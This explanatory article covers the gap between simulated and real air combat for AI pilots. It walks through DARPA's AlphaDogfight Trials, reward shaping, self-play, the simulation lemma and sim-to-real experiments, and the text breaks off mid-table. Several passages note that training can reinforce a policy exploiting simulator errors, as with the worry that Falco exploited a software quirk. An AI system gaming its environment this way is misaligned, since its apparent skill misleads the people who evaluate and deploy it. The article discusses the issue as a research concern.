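# The gap between simulated and real air combat for AI pilots

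## How AI pilots are trained and what their simulators leave out

An AI pilot is software, usually a trained neural network, that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres and sometimes its tactics. It learns to do this in simulation, whereas an ordinary autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, for example to hold a height or to climb away from rising ground. Engineers build a simulated aircraft and enemy, score the outcome of each fight, and run a learning program through millions or billions of fights until it wins most of them.

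Air combat takes two broad forms. In a dogfight, aircraft fight within visual range, and each pilot tries to point their aircraft's nose at the opponent while staying out of the opponent's line of fire. In beyond-visual-range combat, aircraft find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles from a distance, so much of the skill is judging what a contact is, when to shoot and when to turn away.

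As of late 2026, AI pilots routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, reports that one is flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet with a human pilot aboard. The next step is beyond-visual-range combat. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Swedish company Saab has tried this with an AI pilot in a Gripen E fighter. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly under a human pilot's direction, have begun to practise it in groups, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

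AI pilots of this kind learn to fight in simulators, and every simulator simplifies reality. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a program performs in its simulator and in a real aircraft. DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 help show where such a gap comes from, because both the organisers and one finalist published a detailed account of what their simulator contained.

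### The AlphaDogfight simulator

The trials were a precursor to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme in which DARPA planned to take AI pilots from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. The eight teams ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm and had less than a year to prepare, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

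The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the arena for the simulated dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes one-on-one fights between simulated F-16s, with an open-source program, JSBSim, computing how each aircraft moved in response to its controls. The teams supplied only the software that flew the aircraft.

DARPA started with the dogfight because it suits machine learning. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" in Aviation Week's article on the final, *DARPA*. The rules are fixed, somebody wins, and a computer can run the fight much faster than real time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), by the Lockheed Martin team that came second, points out that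 human pilots must also master close manoeuvring before they move on to escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

### Learning from a reward

Both finalists used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. At each step, the simulator gives the program an observation, a list of numbers that describe the fight at that moment. The program's policy, a neural network, turns the observation into control settings. The simulator then works out what happens next and returns a reward, which can be positive or negative. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. It aims to increase the total reward over the fight, so a policy can learn to give up a good position now for a better shot later.

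In the AlphaDogfight simulator this exchange could happen 50 times per simulated second. The actions were settings for the F-16's main controls: aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent sat inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, that reached from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet the damage per second was

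(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

which comes to 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

An untrained policy almost never gets its opponent into a 2-degree cone, so it rarely earns a reward and has little to learn from. Lockheed therefore added smaller rewards and penalties along the way, a technique called reward shaping. The policy lost more points the further its aircraft's nose pointed away from the opponent. It also lost points for flying low, with a penalty that rose from near zero at 1,400 feet to near four points at 1,200.

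The rewards used in training determine how the finished program fights. Lockheed trained three policies and a fourth that switched between them ten times a second. One policy's reward favoured a position behind the opponent's tail. Pope and colleagues report that the other two, whose rewards had no such term, learned to attack from every side, including head on. DeMay and colleagues caution that reward shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour. To train their own practice opponents, they preferred a curriculum, in which the program starts with an easy version of the task and the designers make it harder step by step.

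### Learning from copies of itself

A program in training also needs opponents, and scripted ones soon become too easy. The usual solution is self-play. In the system DeMay and colleagues built, the program fights a pool of its earlier versions, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it wins a large enough share of these fights, a frozen copy of it joins the pool and training continues, so the opponents improve at the same pace as the program.

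Heron Systems, the small company that won the trials, trained a league of 102 AI pilots that differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Its winning program, Falco, fought billions of dogfights against this league over about five weeks. Benjamin Bell, the lead developer, told Aviation Week that the league made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent it met, including the human.

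That robustness is limited because a league varies the opponents a program faces but not the simulated world they fly in. All 102 opponents flew the same simulated F-16 through the same simulated air.

When Lockheed's team moved its program to a different type of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one millionth, probably because the chips round numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences added up and sometimes turned a loss into a win or a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimals during training. Errors far smaller than those of any real sensor can therefore change the outcome of a single fight, but because the results changed in both directions, there is no evidence here that the program became worse on average.

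A simpler simulator also saves money. Each of Lockheed's three fighting policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, on a rented machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards that could run only 21 copies of the simulation at once. The flight model was the bottleneck. Adding anything else to the simulated world would have made each fight slower to compute, and the method depends on running an enormous number of fights.

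### Five wins to none

The final took place online from August 18 to 20, 2020. Heron beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4 and then faced a human pilot from the Air National Guard, call sign "Banger", who had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. They fought five times from neutral positions at different altitudes. Heron's Falco won all five, mostly with very accurate shots in the first seconds after the aircraft passed each other.

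Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, after taking it down towards the minimum altitude. The tactic was sensible because Heron's AI pilots had hit that limit in almost half of their defensive situations earlier in the programme, but by August the company had trained them to avoid it. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course five to none, so the result did not depend on one exceptional program.

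A bigger issue is that the simulator gave the AI pilots the exact positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft at every step, along with the opponent's remaining health. Pope and colleagues note that these figures included no modelled sensor noise. A real aircraft would get this information from sensors, and it could be incomplete, late or wrong.

Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. The laboratory had added displays to the headset's view that marked the enemy aircraft and showed its distance, its relative altitude, how fast the two aircraft were closing, and the health of both. DeMay and colleagues write that they meant these displays to match what the AI pilot received. But in The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, Heron's developers describe the human as being at a distinct disadvantage, with only a pair of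 eyes and a low-resolution headset. The two accounts are compatible, because similar quantities may have been available to both pilots in different forms. A human has to find them on a display and read them in the middle of a turn, while a network receives them directly as numbers.

The effects of other differences are harder to judge. Banger felt no g-forces, which spared him a great deal of physical strain but also removed cues that pilots rely on. The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) discusses a video in which the former F-16 pilot C.W. Lemoine makes this point and adds that real fighter pilots do not practise dogfighting in simulators for this reason. Banger also had habits from peacetime training, where the rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict head-on gunshots. Falco had never trained under those rules.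 They would not apply in a war, so this difference affects the fairness of the contest more than its realism. The 500-foot rule still has some use in combat, however, because a pilot who shoots down an aircraft at very short range may fly through the debris.

The simulator also had no trigger. Damage began as soon as the cone touched the target, so Falco never had to decide when to fire. Bell told Aviation Week that training data for that decision is very sparse.

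### What the critics said, and the reply

The organisers were open about much of this. DeMay and colleagues conclude that the best programs could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Colonel Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who ran the programme for DARPA, said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", and he raised the possibility that Falco had been exploiting some quirk of the software. The worry is well founded for reinforcement learning in general, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits an error in the simulator and looks like skill there. Javorsek noted that some of Falco's behaviour was peculiar, but he offered no evidence that it had exploited such an error.

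Edward Hunt, in *Welcome to the future of air combat* for the Royal Aeronautical Society, lists missiles, radar, a wingman, other threats, worries about fuel, and rules of engagement (the orders governing when and against what a pilot may use force) among the things the simulated fight left out. His sharpest criticism is that Falco's tactics covered only the next five to ten seconds, which he considers almost a sure way to lose a real fight with several aircraft and several kinds of weapon. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, wrote on the night of the final that people should call her when the AI could tell combatants from non-combatants.

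DARPA replied that the trials were a first step. Javorsek told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the plan was to move the work from the digital environment into the real world, which he called "a pretty important jump to make". Hunt accepts this reasoning, since an experiment with few variables is easier to interpret. The trials tested what an AI pilot could do at that stage and were not meant to settle whether machines or humans fight better.

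Some people, at times including Javorsek, did not keep to that reading. On a slide in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), he wrote that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat", and then listed as not debatable that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The first claim holds if the aspect is aiming a gun while knowing exactly where the target is. The second is a claim about war, which five simulated gunfights cannot support even if it turns out to be true.

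### What was missing

The table lists six complications of a real sortie that were absent from the trials. Hunt mentions the lack of a wingman, other threats and rules of engagement, and Heron's developers described wind as a challenge still to come. The absence of equipment failures and ground-based air defences is inferred, because neither of the two technical accounts describes them as part of the simulator.

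| Complication | In the AlphaDogfight Trials | Why it matters in a real sortie |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | No wind, cloud or rain in the published descriptions | Wind and turbulence push the aircraft off its path, and cloud can hide the opponent from cameras and infrared sensors. |
| Equipment failures | No faults in the published descriptions | An aircraft with a dead sensor or a jammed control surface no longer responds like the one the policy learned to fly. |
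| Air defences | One opponent in the air and no threat from the ground | A turn that wins the dogfight may carry the aircraft into the range of a missile battery. |
| Teammates | One aircraft against one | Fighters normally work in groups, so a pilot has to keep clear of friends and cope when one of them drops off the data link, the radio connection through which aircraft exchange data. |
| Uncertain identity | The other aircraft was always the enemy | A contact may be friendly or civilian, and silence in reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, does not prove that it is hostile. |
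| Changed orders | One goal from start to finish | A commander may call off an attack, switch the target or tighten the rules of engagement while the aircraft is already on its way. |

These gaps affect different parts of the training loop. Weather and equipment failures change what happens after the policy moves the controls. Air defences and teammates would have to be added to the policy's observations. Identity and orders are a more basic problem because they change which actions should be rewarded. In the trials, pointing the gun at the other aircraft was always right, so the policies had no reason to hold fire, and more fights in the same simulator would not have changed that.

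Pope and colleagues at Lockheed knew that their simulator needed work. To prepare for the move to real aircraft, they proposed training with imperfect and partial information, with the flight characteristics of other aircraft, and with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and sensors during training so that the policy does not come to depend on one setting. These measures cover how an aircraft flies and what it can sense, but not how to decide whether the other aircraft is an enemy or what to do when the orders change.

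## What theory says about taking a trained policy out of its simulator

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a problem like air combat as a Markov decision process. Its state contains everything about the fight that affects what happens next, such as the positions, speeds and fuel of all the aircraft. The actions and rewards are those of the training loop, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the chosen action. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *g*ᵗ, where the discount factor *g* is slightly below 1.

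A Markov decision process is enough to describe the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the observations were exact. A real aircraft has imperfect sensors, so the description has to separate the true state from what the sensors observe. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) use a partially observable Markov decision process for this, and note that it reduces to the simpler model if the sensors report the full state without noise.

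A single observation may fit many states. For example, a long-range radar contact could be an enemy fighter or an airliner. The best a policy can do is act on a belief, a set of probabilities for the possible states, updated with every new observation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief keeps everything from past observations that matters for the decision. Finding the best policy is much harder, and if the problem has no time limit, no algorithm can do it exactly in every case, so designers use approximations.

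When several aircraft are involved, each has its own observations and rewards, and the next state depends on all their actions. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) both model air combat this way. For any one AI pilot, the other pilots are part of the environment, so a change in their behaviour has the same effect as a change in the laws of motion.

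### Five kinds of mismatch

A simulator can be wrong about each of these parts.

| What differs from the simulator | Part of the decision process | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How the aircraft responds | Transitions | Wind, a damaged wing, an engine that gives less thrust |
| What the sensors report | Observations | Cloud, noise, delay |
| A relevant fact that the policy cannot observe | State | Whether a contact is friendly or hostile |
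| How others behave | Transitions, through the other agents' actions | An enemy with unfamiliar tactics, a missile battery, a teammate who drops off the data link |
| What counts as success | Reward | An order to break off or to switch targets |

One complication can cause several mismatches, as weather does through wind and cloud.

Some simulators already model part of this. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, describe a Norwegian air combat simulator that separates each aircraft's true state from what its pilot perceives through sensors and data link messages. To run faster, its flight model leaves out gravity and air pressure. Strand and colleagues also warn that AI pilots may fail in environments only slightly different from the one they learned in.

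Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the gap between a simulator and reality from the gap in a policy's performance between the two. They argue that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can perform well despite the differences. It is more useful to ask how much a given simulator error can reduce performance.

### The simulation lemma

A result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on that cost. It measures the simulator's error by total variation, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. Total variation is 0 if the simulator gets every probability right and 1 if its predicted outcomes never occur. Suppose that the error is at most *e* at every step, whatever the state and action, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, meaning its expected total of discounted rewards, then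 differs between simulator and reality by at most

*g* × *e* / (1 − *g*)²

To see why, suppose the real fight and the simulated fight run side by side from the same state, and the policy picks the same action in both. The two sets of probabilities for the next state overlap by at least 1 − *e*, so the fights can be paired so that they reach the same next state with at least that probability. The chance that they part at any particular step is therefore at most *e*, and until they part they earn the same rewards.

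In the worst case, after the two fights part, one earns 1 at every later step and the other earns nothing. Those rewards add up to 1 + *g* + *g*² and so on, which equals 1 / (1 − *g*). The loss starts one step after the fights part, so it is multiplied by *g*. If they part at a later step, the loss is the same but discounted by the time already gone. Adding up the discounts for all the steps at which the fights might part gives another 1 / (1 − *g*), and multiplying everything together gives the limit.

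Take a fight that lasts 200 seconds, with 10 decisions a second, or 2,000 steps in all. Let *e* be 0.001, so that the simulator misplaces one thousandth of the probability at each step. The chance that the real and simulated fights have parted by the end is at most

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰

or about 86%. To bring this ceiling down to 5%, the error per step would have to be about one in 39,000.

The lemma itself does even worse on these numbers. A discount factor of 0.9995 gives the future a total weight of 2,000 steps, so no policy can have a value above 2,000. The lemma limits the difference to 3,998, which is no limit at all. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to double counting, since two fights can part for the first time only once. Their corrected limit is

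*g* × *e* / ((1 − *g*) × (1 − *g* + *g* × *e*))

which comes to about 1,333 here, or two thirds of the maximum. (Their paper states the error on a scale twice as large as total variation.) They also prove that nobody can improve on this limit without further assumptions. Their example has one state that pays 1 for ever and another that pays nothing for ever, and the simulator and reality disagree about the small chance of falling from the good state into the bad one. Being shot down or flying into the ground is a loss of this kind, because nothing the policy does afterwards can make up for it.

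The lemma also needs *e* to hold in every state the policy can reach, not just on average over typical flights, because training moves the policy away from typical states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to return to repeatedly. Javorsek's worry that Falco was exploiting a quirk of the software was about such a transition. The paper proposes searching for policies that expose the largest differences between the simulator and the real system and correcting the simulator there, but the corrections have to come from data about the real system.

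### Why the worst case is usually too gloomy

Total variation is a harsh way to measure errors in flight. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) points out that it equals 1 whenever the predicted and real outcomes do not overlap, however close they are. If the simulator places the aircraft one centimetre from where it really ends up, *e* is 1 and the lemma allows any result.

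They measure the distance between the outcomes instead. Let *d* be the largest error in a single step, and let *K* be the factor by which a step can stretch the gap between two nearby states. After *n* steps the total error is at most

*d* × (1 + *K* + *K*² + … + *K*ⁿ⁻¹)

The total error depends heavily on *K*. Suppose the simulator is off by 10 centimetres per step. If *K* is 0.9, each step shrinks the errors left over from earlier ones, and the total never exceeds one metre. If *K* is exactly 1, the errors add up to 200 metres after 2,000 steps. If *K* is 1.01, the formula gives more than 4 million kilometres after the same number of steps, which is too large to be informative.

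This result holds for a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whereas a policy with feedback chooses each action after a new observation. If a gust rolls the aircraft two degrees too far, the next observation includes the new bank angle and the policy can roll back. The real path then differs from the simulated one at almost every step, yet both aircraft may reach the same firing position. Good feedback keeps bringing the two paths back together, but the lemma assumes they never rejoin after they first diverge.

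Some evidence suggests that the limits overshoot in practice. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derived a distance-based limit and compared it with the real loss in 525 test cases. The limit held in all of them and, at the median, was about 65 times the real loss. In a few cases the loss came within a fraction of a percent of the limit, so the worst case does occur. All the tests used simple mathematical systems without randomness, so the factor of 65 can't be assumed to apply to aircraft. More practical evidence is that policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing, which Aljalbout and colleagues count among the method's successes.

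Feedback can also make errors worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic policy trained to copy an expert's recorded actions can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof centres on a pair of systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable. The recordings do not reveal which system the learner is in, and actions that steady one can destabilise the other. In an accompanying experiment, the learned policies eventually produced larger errors than applying no control at all.

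The theorem does not cover AI pilots such as Falco, which learned by trial and error in a simulator, including from the results of their own mistakes. But the mechanism is relevant to a damaged aircraft, because a policy that has learned how hard to push the controls of a healthy F-16 may push too hard, or the wrong way, when the aircraft responds differently. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise analyzes growing errors in terms of stability, meaning how strongly a system reacts to a small disturbance. Whether feedback helps therefore depends on the combination of policy and aircraft.

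### What feedback cannot correct

Feedback can correct only errors that show up in the observations. An AI pilot can correct for misjudging the wind because the resulting drift is measurable. But if it mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the attack may go as planned, with every observation matching the simulator until the friendly aircraft is destroyed.

Evidence can still improve a belief about an aircraft's identity, but the result depends heavily on the starting belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile aircraft never answer an IFF challenge and friendly ones fail to answer one time in ten. If half of all contacts are hostile, a silent contact has about a 9% chance of being friendly. If only one contact in ten is hostile, the chance is 47%. If every contact is hostile, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials, no evidence can change the belief. The mix of contacts in a neural network's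 training has a similar influence, even if the network does not calculate such probabilities.

Designers sometimes train an expert policy on the simulator's full state and then train a second policy to imitate it from observations alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as requiring less computation than learning from observations directly but notes that its failures are well documented. It could fail, for example, when the second policy has to identify a contact. An expert that receives the identity of every contact has no need to fly closer for a look, so the second policy gets no examples of doing so.

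Conditions that were absent from training can act like hidden facts even when the sensors work perfectly. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a guessing game in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. A program saw a picture of a piece of clothing and had to name it. It lost a point for each wrong answer and then tried again with the same picture. On the training pictures it learned to be right the first time, so it never had to learn what to do after a mistake. When it got a new picture wrong, it gave the same wrong answer at every later step. A version that ruled out failed answers was no better in training but did better on new pictures.

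The paper also proves that ordinary training can produce policies that perform arbitrarily worse than the best possible policy in new conditions. For an AI pilot, the equivalent of the repeated guess would be to keep commanding a turn that the damaged aircraft can no longer make. The observations would show that the turn was not happening, but the policy would have learned no other response.

Feedback can't correct for a changed objective, because the policy receives rewards only in training. In flight, it receives only observations. If its orders change, it keeps doing what used to earn rewards, unless the orders are among its inputs and it has been trained to respond to them. The full version of the simulation lemma has a separate term for this, *r* / (1 − *g*), where *r* is the largest error in the reward for a single step. If behavior that used to earn the full reward is worthless under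 the new orders, *r* is 1 and the term equals the highest total reward any policy could earn. The lemma then guarantees nothing about the policy's performance, even if the simulator models the aircraft perfectly.

### Opponents outside the training pool

Researchers can use Go to study the behaviour of others in isolation. A Go program trains on exactly the game it later plays, with fixed rules and the whole board in view, so only the opponent can be unfamiliar. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a program that beats human professionals, lost to specially trained opponents that were too weak to beat most amateurs. KataGo had learned by self-play, as AI pilots often do.

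KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the successful attack to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the new versions defended well against the original attacker, but a newly trained opponent using a different attack beat one of them in 91% of games. That attack worked less well when KataGo had more time to search ahead.

These opponents practised against KataGo itself. To do the same, an enemy air force would need a copy of the AI pilot, or at least a good imitation. But unfamiliar behaviour can cause trouble even when the opponent hasn't prepared this way. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small drones to chase and evade each other in simulation, and found that some responded badly or crashed when their opponent flew erratically or hovered. Each drone had trained only against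 the latest version of its opponent, and the paper recommends a more varied pool. Heron's league was such a pool, so Falco was probably less fragile against unfamiliar behaviour than the drones were.

### Combinations and unfamiliar inputs

Complications also occur together. Ten complications, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Their effects need not add up, so ten tests, one for each complication, may not be enough. An aircraft may be able to land with a jammed rudder in still air, and with a working rudder in a crosswind, but not with a jammed rudder in a crosswind. Flying each combination once, at one flight a day, would take nearly three years and would cover only one strength of wind and one kind of failure.

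The number of possible combinations of complications is less of a problem for training. If each complication appears independently in 1% of simulated fights, any particular three coincide about once in a million fights, or a thousand times in a billion. Domain randomisation relies on running enough fights for such combinations to occur. But it can only combine complications that somebody has put into the simulator, and the simulator has to model their combined effect correctly.

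An ordinary neural network turns any list of numbers into control settings, so nothing in it makes an AI pilot stop when it meets a situation unlike its training. Having the network report its confidence may not catch these situations. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network can report high confidence far from its training data when it sorts inputs into classes. Far from that data, the score of each class continues in a straight line. The lines have different slopes, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the reported confidence approaches 100%.

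Strictly, the theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and sensor readings are bounded. Networks also do not always become more confident on strange inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing any input. This is reassuring only if the constant is a safe answer, and for a network trained mostly on enemies, it would be to label a new contact "enemy".

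A trained program's estimates of risk can be unreliable even in the environment it was trained in. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, examined programs that had learned simple video games and that predicted a range of outcomes for each action. When a program's predictions implied a trade-off in risk between its two best actions, Prasad restarted the game from that moment and played out each action 2,000 times. Between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs turned out to be false. The same procedure confirmed nearly all the real trade-offs in a test game with known risks, so the check itself was not at fault. The games are far simpler than air combat, but the result is a reason not to use an AI pilot's own estimate of risk as the only warning of danger.

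### The number that theory cannot supply

Using any limit in this section requires already knowing the size of an error, whether *e*, *d* or *r*. The mathematics does not give that size for an F-16 in turbulence or a Gripen with a faulty sensor. Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that simulators commonly miss, including chaotic airflow, parts that bend under load, and wear as a machine ages. Their list shows where to look for errors but contains no figures for any particular aircraft.

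Methods for certifying a policy before it leaves the simulator face the same difficulty. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) designs controllers with a probabilistic guarantee, but it uses a detailed simulator in place of the real machine, so the guarantee covers only the gap between a simple model and that simulator. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) estimates the gap from observations of the true system, and the estimate holds only with a stated probability. For an AI pilot, those observations have to come from real flights, and the error measured in calm air with an undamaged aircraft does not limit how large the error could be in a storm or after damage.

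## Simulation experiments that put complications back

Flight data is expensive, so researchers often use a second simulated setting as a substitute for reality. They train an AI pilot in one setting, deliberately change something about the setting, and count how often the pilot still wins.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested a policy in aircraft it had not trained on. The simulator stages beyond-visual-range fights with radar and missiles. Sun and Tan trained the policy only on the F-16 and then, without further training, had it fly the F-16 and four other fighters against a scripted opponent, with 960 fights in each aircraft. In the four unfamiliar aircraft, it won 45.50% of its fights when each aircraft had a controller fitted to it, but only 13.21% when they all used the F-16's controller.

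The policy chooses whether to fire and how much to change heading (by up to 45 degrees), height (by up to 80 metres) and speed (by up to 80 metres per second). The controller, a conventional program, then works out how to move the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle to make those changes. The table gives the share of fights won and includes a second policy trained on all five aircraft.

| Aircraft in training | Controller settings | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
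|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 only | Fitted to each aircraft | 52.81% | 47.40% | 22.00% | 80.11% | 32.47% |
| F-16 only | F-16 settings for all | 53.13% | 24.90% | 1.88% | 0.00% | 26.04% |
| All five | Fitted to each aircraft | 65.85% | 52.92% | 33.54% | 77.08% | 47.08% |
| All five | F-16 settings for all | 65.63% | 35.71% | 0.78% | 0.34% | 44.68% |

In the F-22, the same network went from winning four fights in five to winning none when only the controller settings changed. A controller of this type typically compares the commanded heading with the actual one and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The right proportion depends on the aircraft. A setting that turns an F-16 smoothly may turn another fighter too slowly, or swing it past the new heading and back. With a fitted controller, "turn 45 degrees right" has roughly the same effect in every aircraft. This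 keeps the transitions close to those in training, which keeps the error in the simulation lemma small. Without a fitted controller, the policy's commands no longer have the effects they had in training. Sun and Tan report only wins, so the fights the network didn't win could have ended in crashes, defeats or draws.

Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate with fitted controllers from 46.96% to 55.29%, but it did not make up for a wrong controller in the F/A-18 or the F-22.

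Sun and Tan could recover only the totals of an older experiment, not the records of individual fights, and they do not present it as a comparison of training methods. Nobody can tell how much the figures would change if the training were repeated. The simulator also selected the target and the weapon, so the policy handled fewer decisions than a real pilot would.

Other groups have moved AI pilots from one simulator to another. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained AI pilots in their own fast simulator, then connected them to VR-Forces, a program that defence organisations use for tactical exercises. They report an 80% win rate in ten-against-ten fights but don't compare results between the two simulators, so the effect of the move on performance is unknown. Strand and colleagues designed their Norwegian simulator so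 that other simulators can replace it during training. They hope that an AI pilot trained in several simulators will depend less on the quirks of any one. In the simpler experiment they report, a wingman learns to hold formation at a fixed height.

### How rarely the sensors are imperfect

BVR Sim has only incomplete versions of weather, jamming, communications and terrain that hides aircraft from radar. This is normal for the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compared 22 studies from 2019 to 2025. Eleven had no radar. In three more, the radar served only to lock on and guide missiles, and the AI pilot always knew where its opponent was.

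The rest limit sensing in some way, usually a simple one. In a 2023 study by Kong and colleagues, each aircraft's radar reached 20 nautical miles within a restricted cone, and teammates could exchange information only within 6,000 feet of each other. One obstacle to more realistic sensing is that the performance of military radars is usually classified. Pierron and Lahire also found that many studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication, and that fights are often between equal teams of identical aircraft. Their criticism comes partly from industry, since Lahire works for Dassault Aviation, which builds French fighters.

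Some newer simulators restrict what the AI pilot can observe. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AeroJAX, which gives each aircraft a limited cone of view that turns with the aircraft. The design in *UC-PSRO* (2026) includes jammers that cut the links between teammates, so an aircraft loses access to what the others have detected.

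*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a simulated aircraft with out-of-date information. The aircraft had to reach a safe point while avoiding missile zones. It had an old map of the enemy's positions and a forward-looking sensor that could correct the map. In some runs the sensor never detected that a missile zone had moved, and the aircraft flew into it.

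### Training with a poor view of the target

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes the most detailed recent experiment with bad sensors. In it, a policy learns to chase other drones with a 2.9-kilogram propeller aircraft that has one camera in its nose. The target does not shoot back, but the pursuing aircraft has wings and can stall, which makes it more like a fighter than the four-rotor drones in most such research.

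An onboard detection program draws a box around the target in each camera image. In the simulator, van Hamersveld and colleagues added random jitter to this box, offset it slightly for about a second at a time, dropped detections in bursts, and delayed each detection. A Kalman filter, a program that combines noisy measurements with a prediction of how things move, then estimated the target's position and speed from the boxes. The policy received both the estimate and its uncertainty.

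They then changed one condition at a time and ran 144 simulated chases for each setting. For comparison, they tested two conventional guidance methods with the same camera and filter: pure pursuit, which keeps the nose pointed at the target, and proportional navigation, which turns in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing.

The trained policy caught 78% of targets that manoeuvred hard, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. It did worse in conditions that were uncommon in its training. It caught 83.3% of targets when chasing from behind, as it did in most of its training, but 47.2% when the target approached at an angle of 45 degrees. Against targets flying in a straight line at 20 metres per second, faster than most in training, it caught 70.2%, while pure pursuit caught 91.8%.

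Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop at 45 degrees. The approach at that angle is also harder, since pure pursuit, a conventional method that involves no training, had a rate of 29.2%. The result at high speed is better evidence of a gap in training, because the task there was easy for pure pursuit.

### Domain randomisation and its price

Van Hamersveld and colleagues also varied the aircraft itself, using domain randomisation. In this method, designers make a best estimate of each physical property, such as thrust, drag or mass, and choose a range around it. During training, the simulator repeatedly draws new values from these ranges, so the policy trains on thousands of slightly different aircraft. It can't memorise a sequence of commands that suits only one of them and has to respond to what it observes.

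The ranges of variation can be modest. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10% in either direction and mass by 5%, and delayed the controls by up to 40 milliseconds. The resulting policies flew real racing drones without further training.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) compared four ranges of variation in training policies for a small racing drone. Each policy then made three real 12-second flights around a course of gates, and the simulator repeated each flight from the same starting point.

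| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight | Average real speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 | 6.5 |
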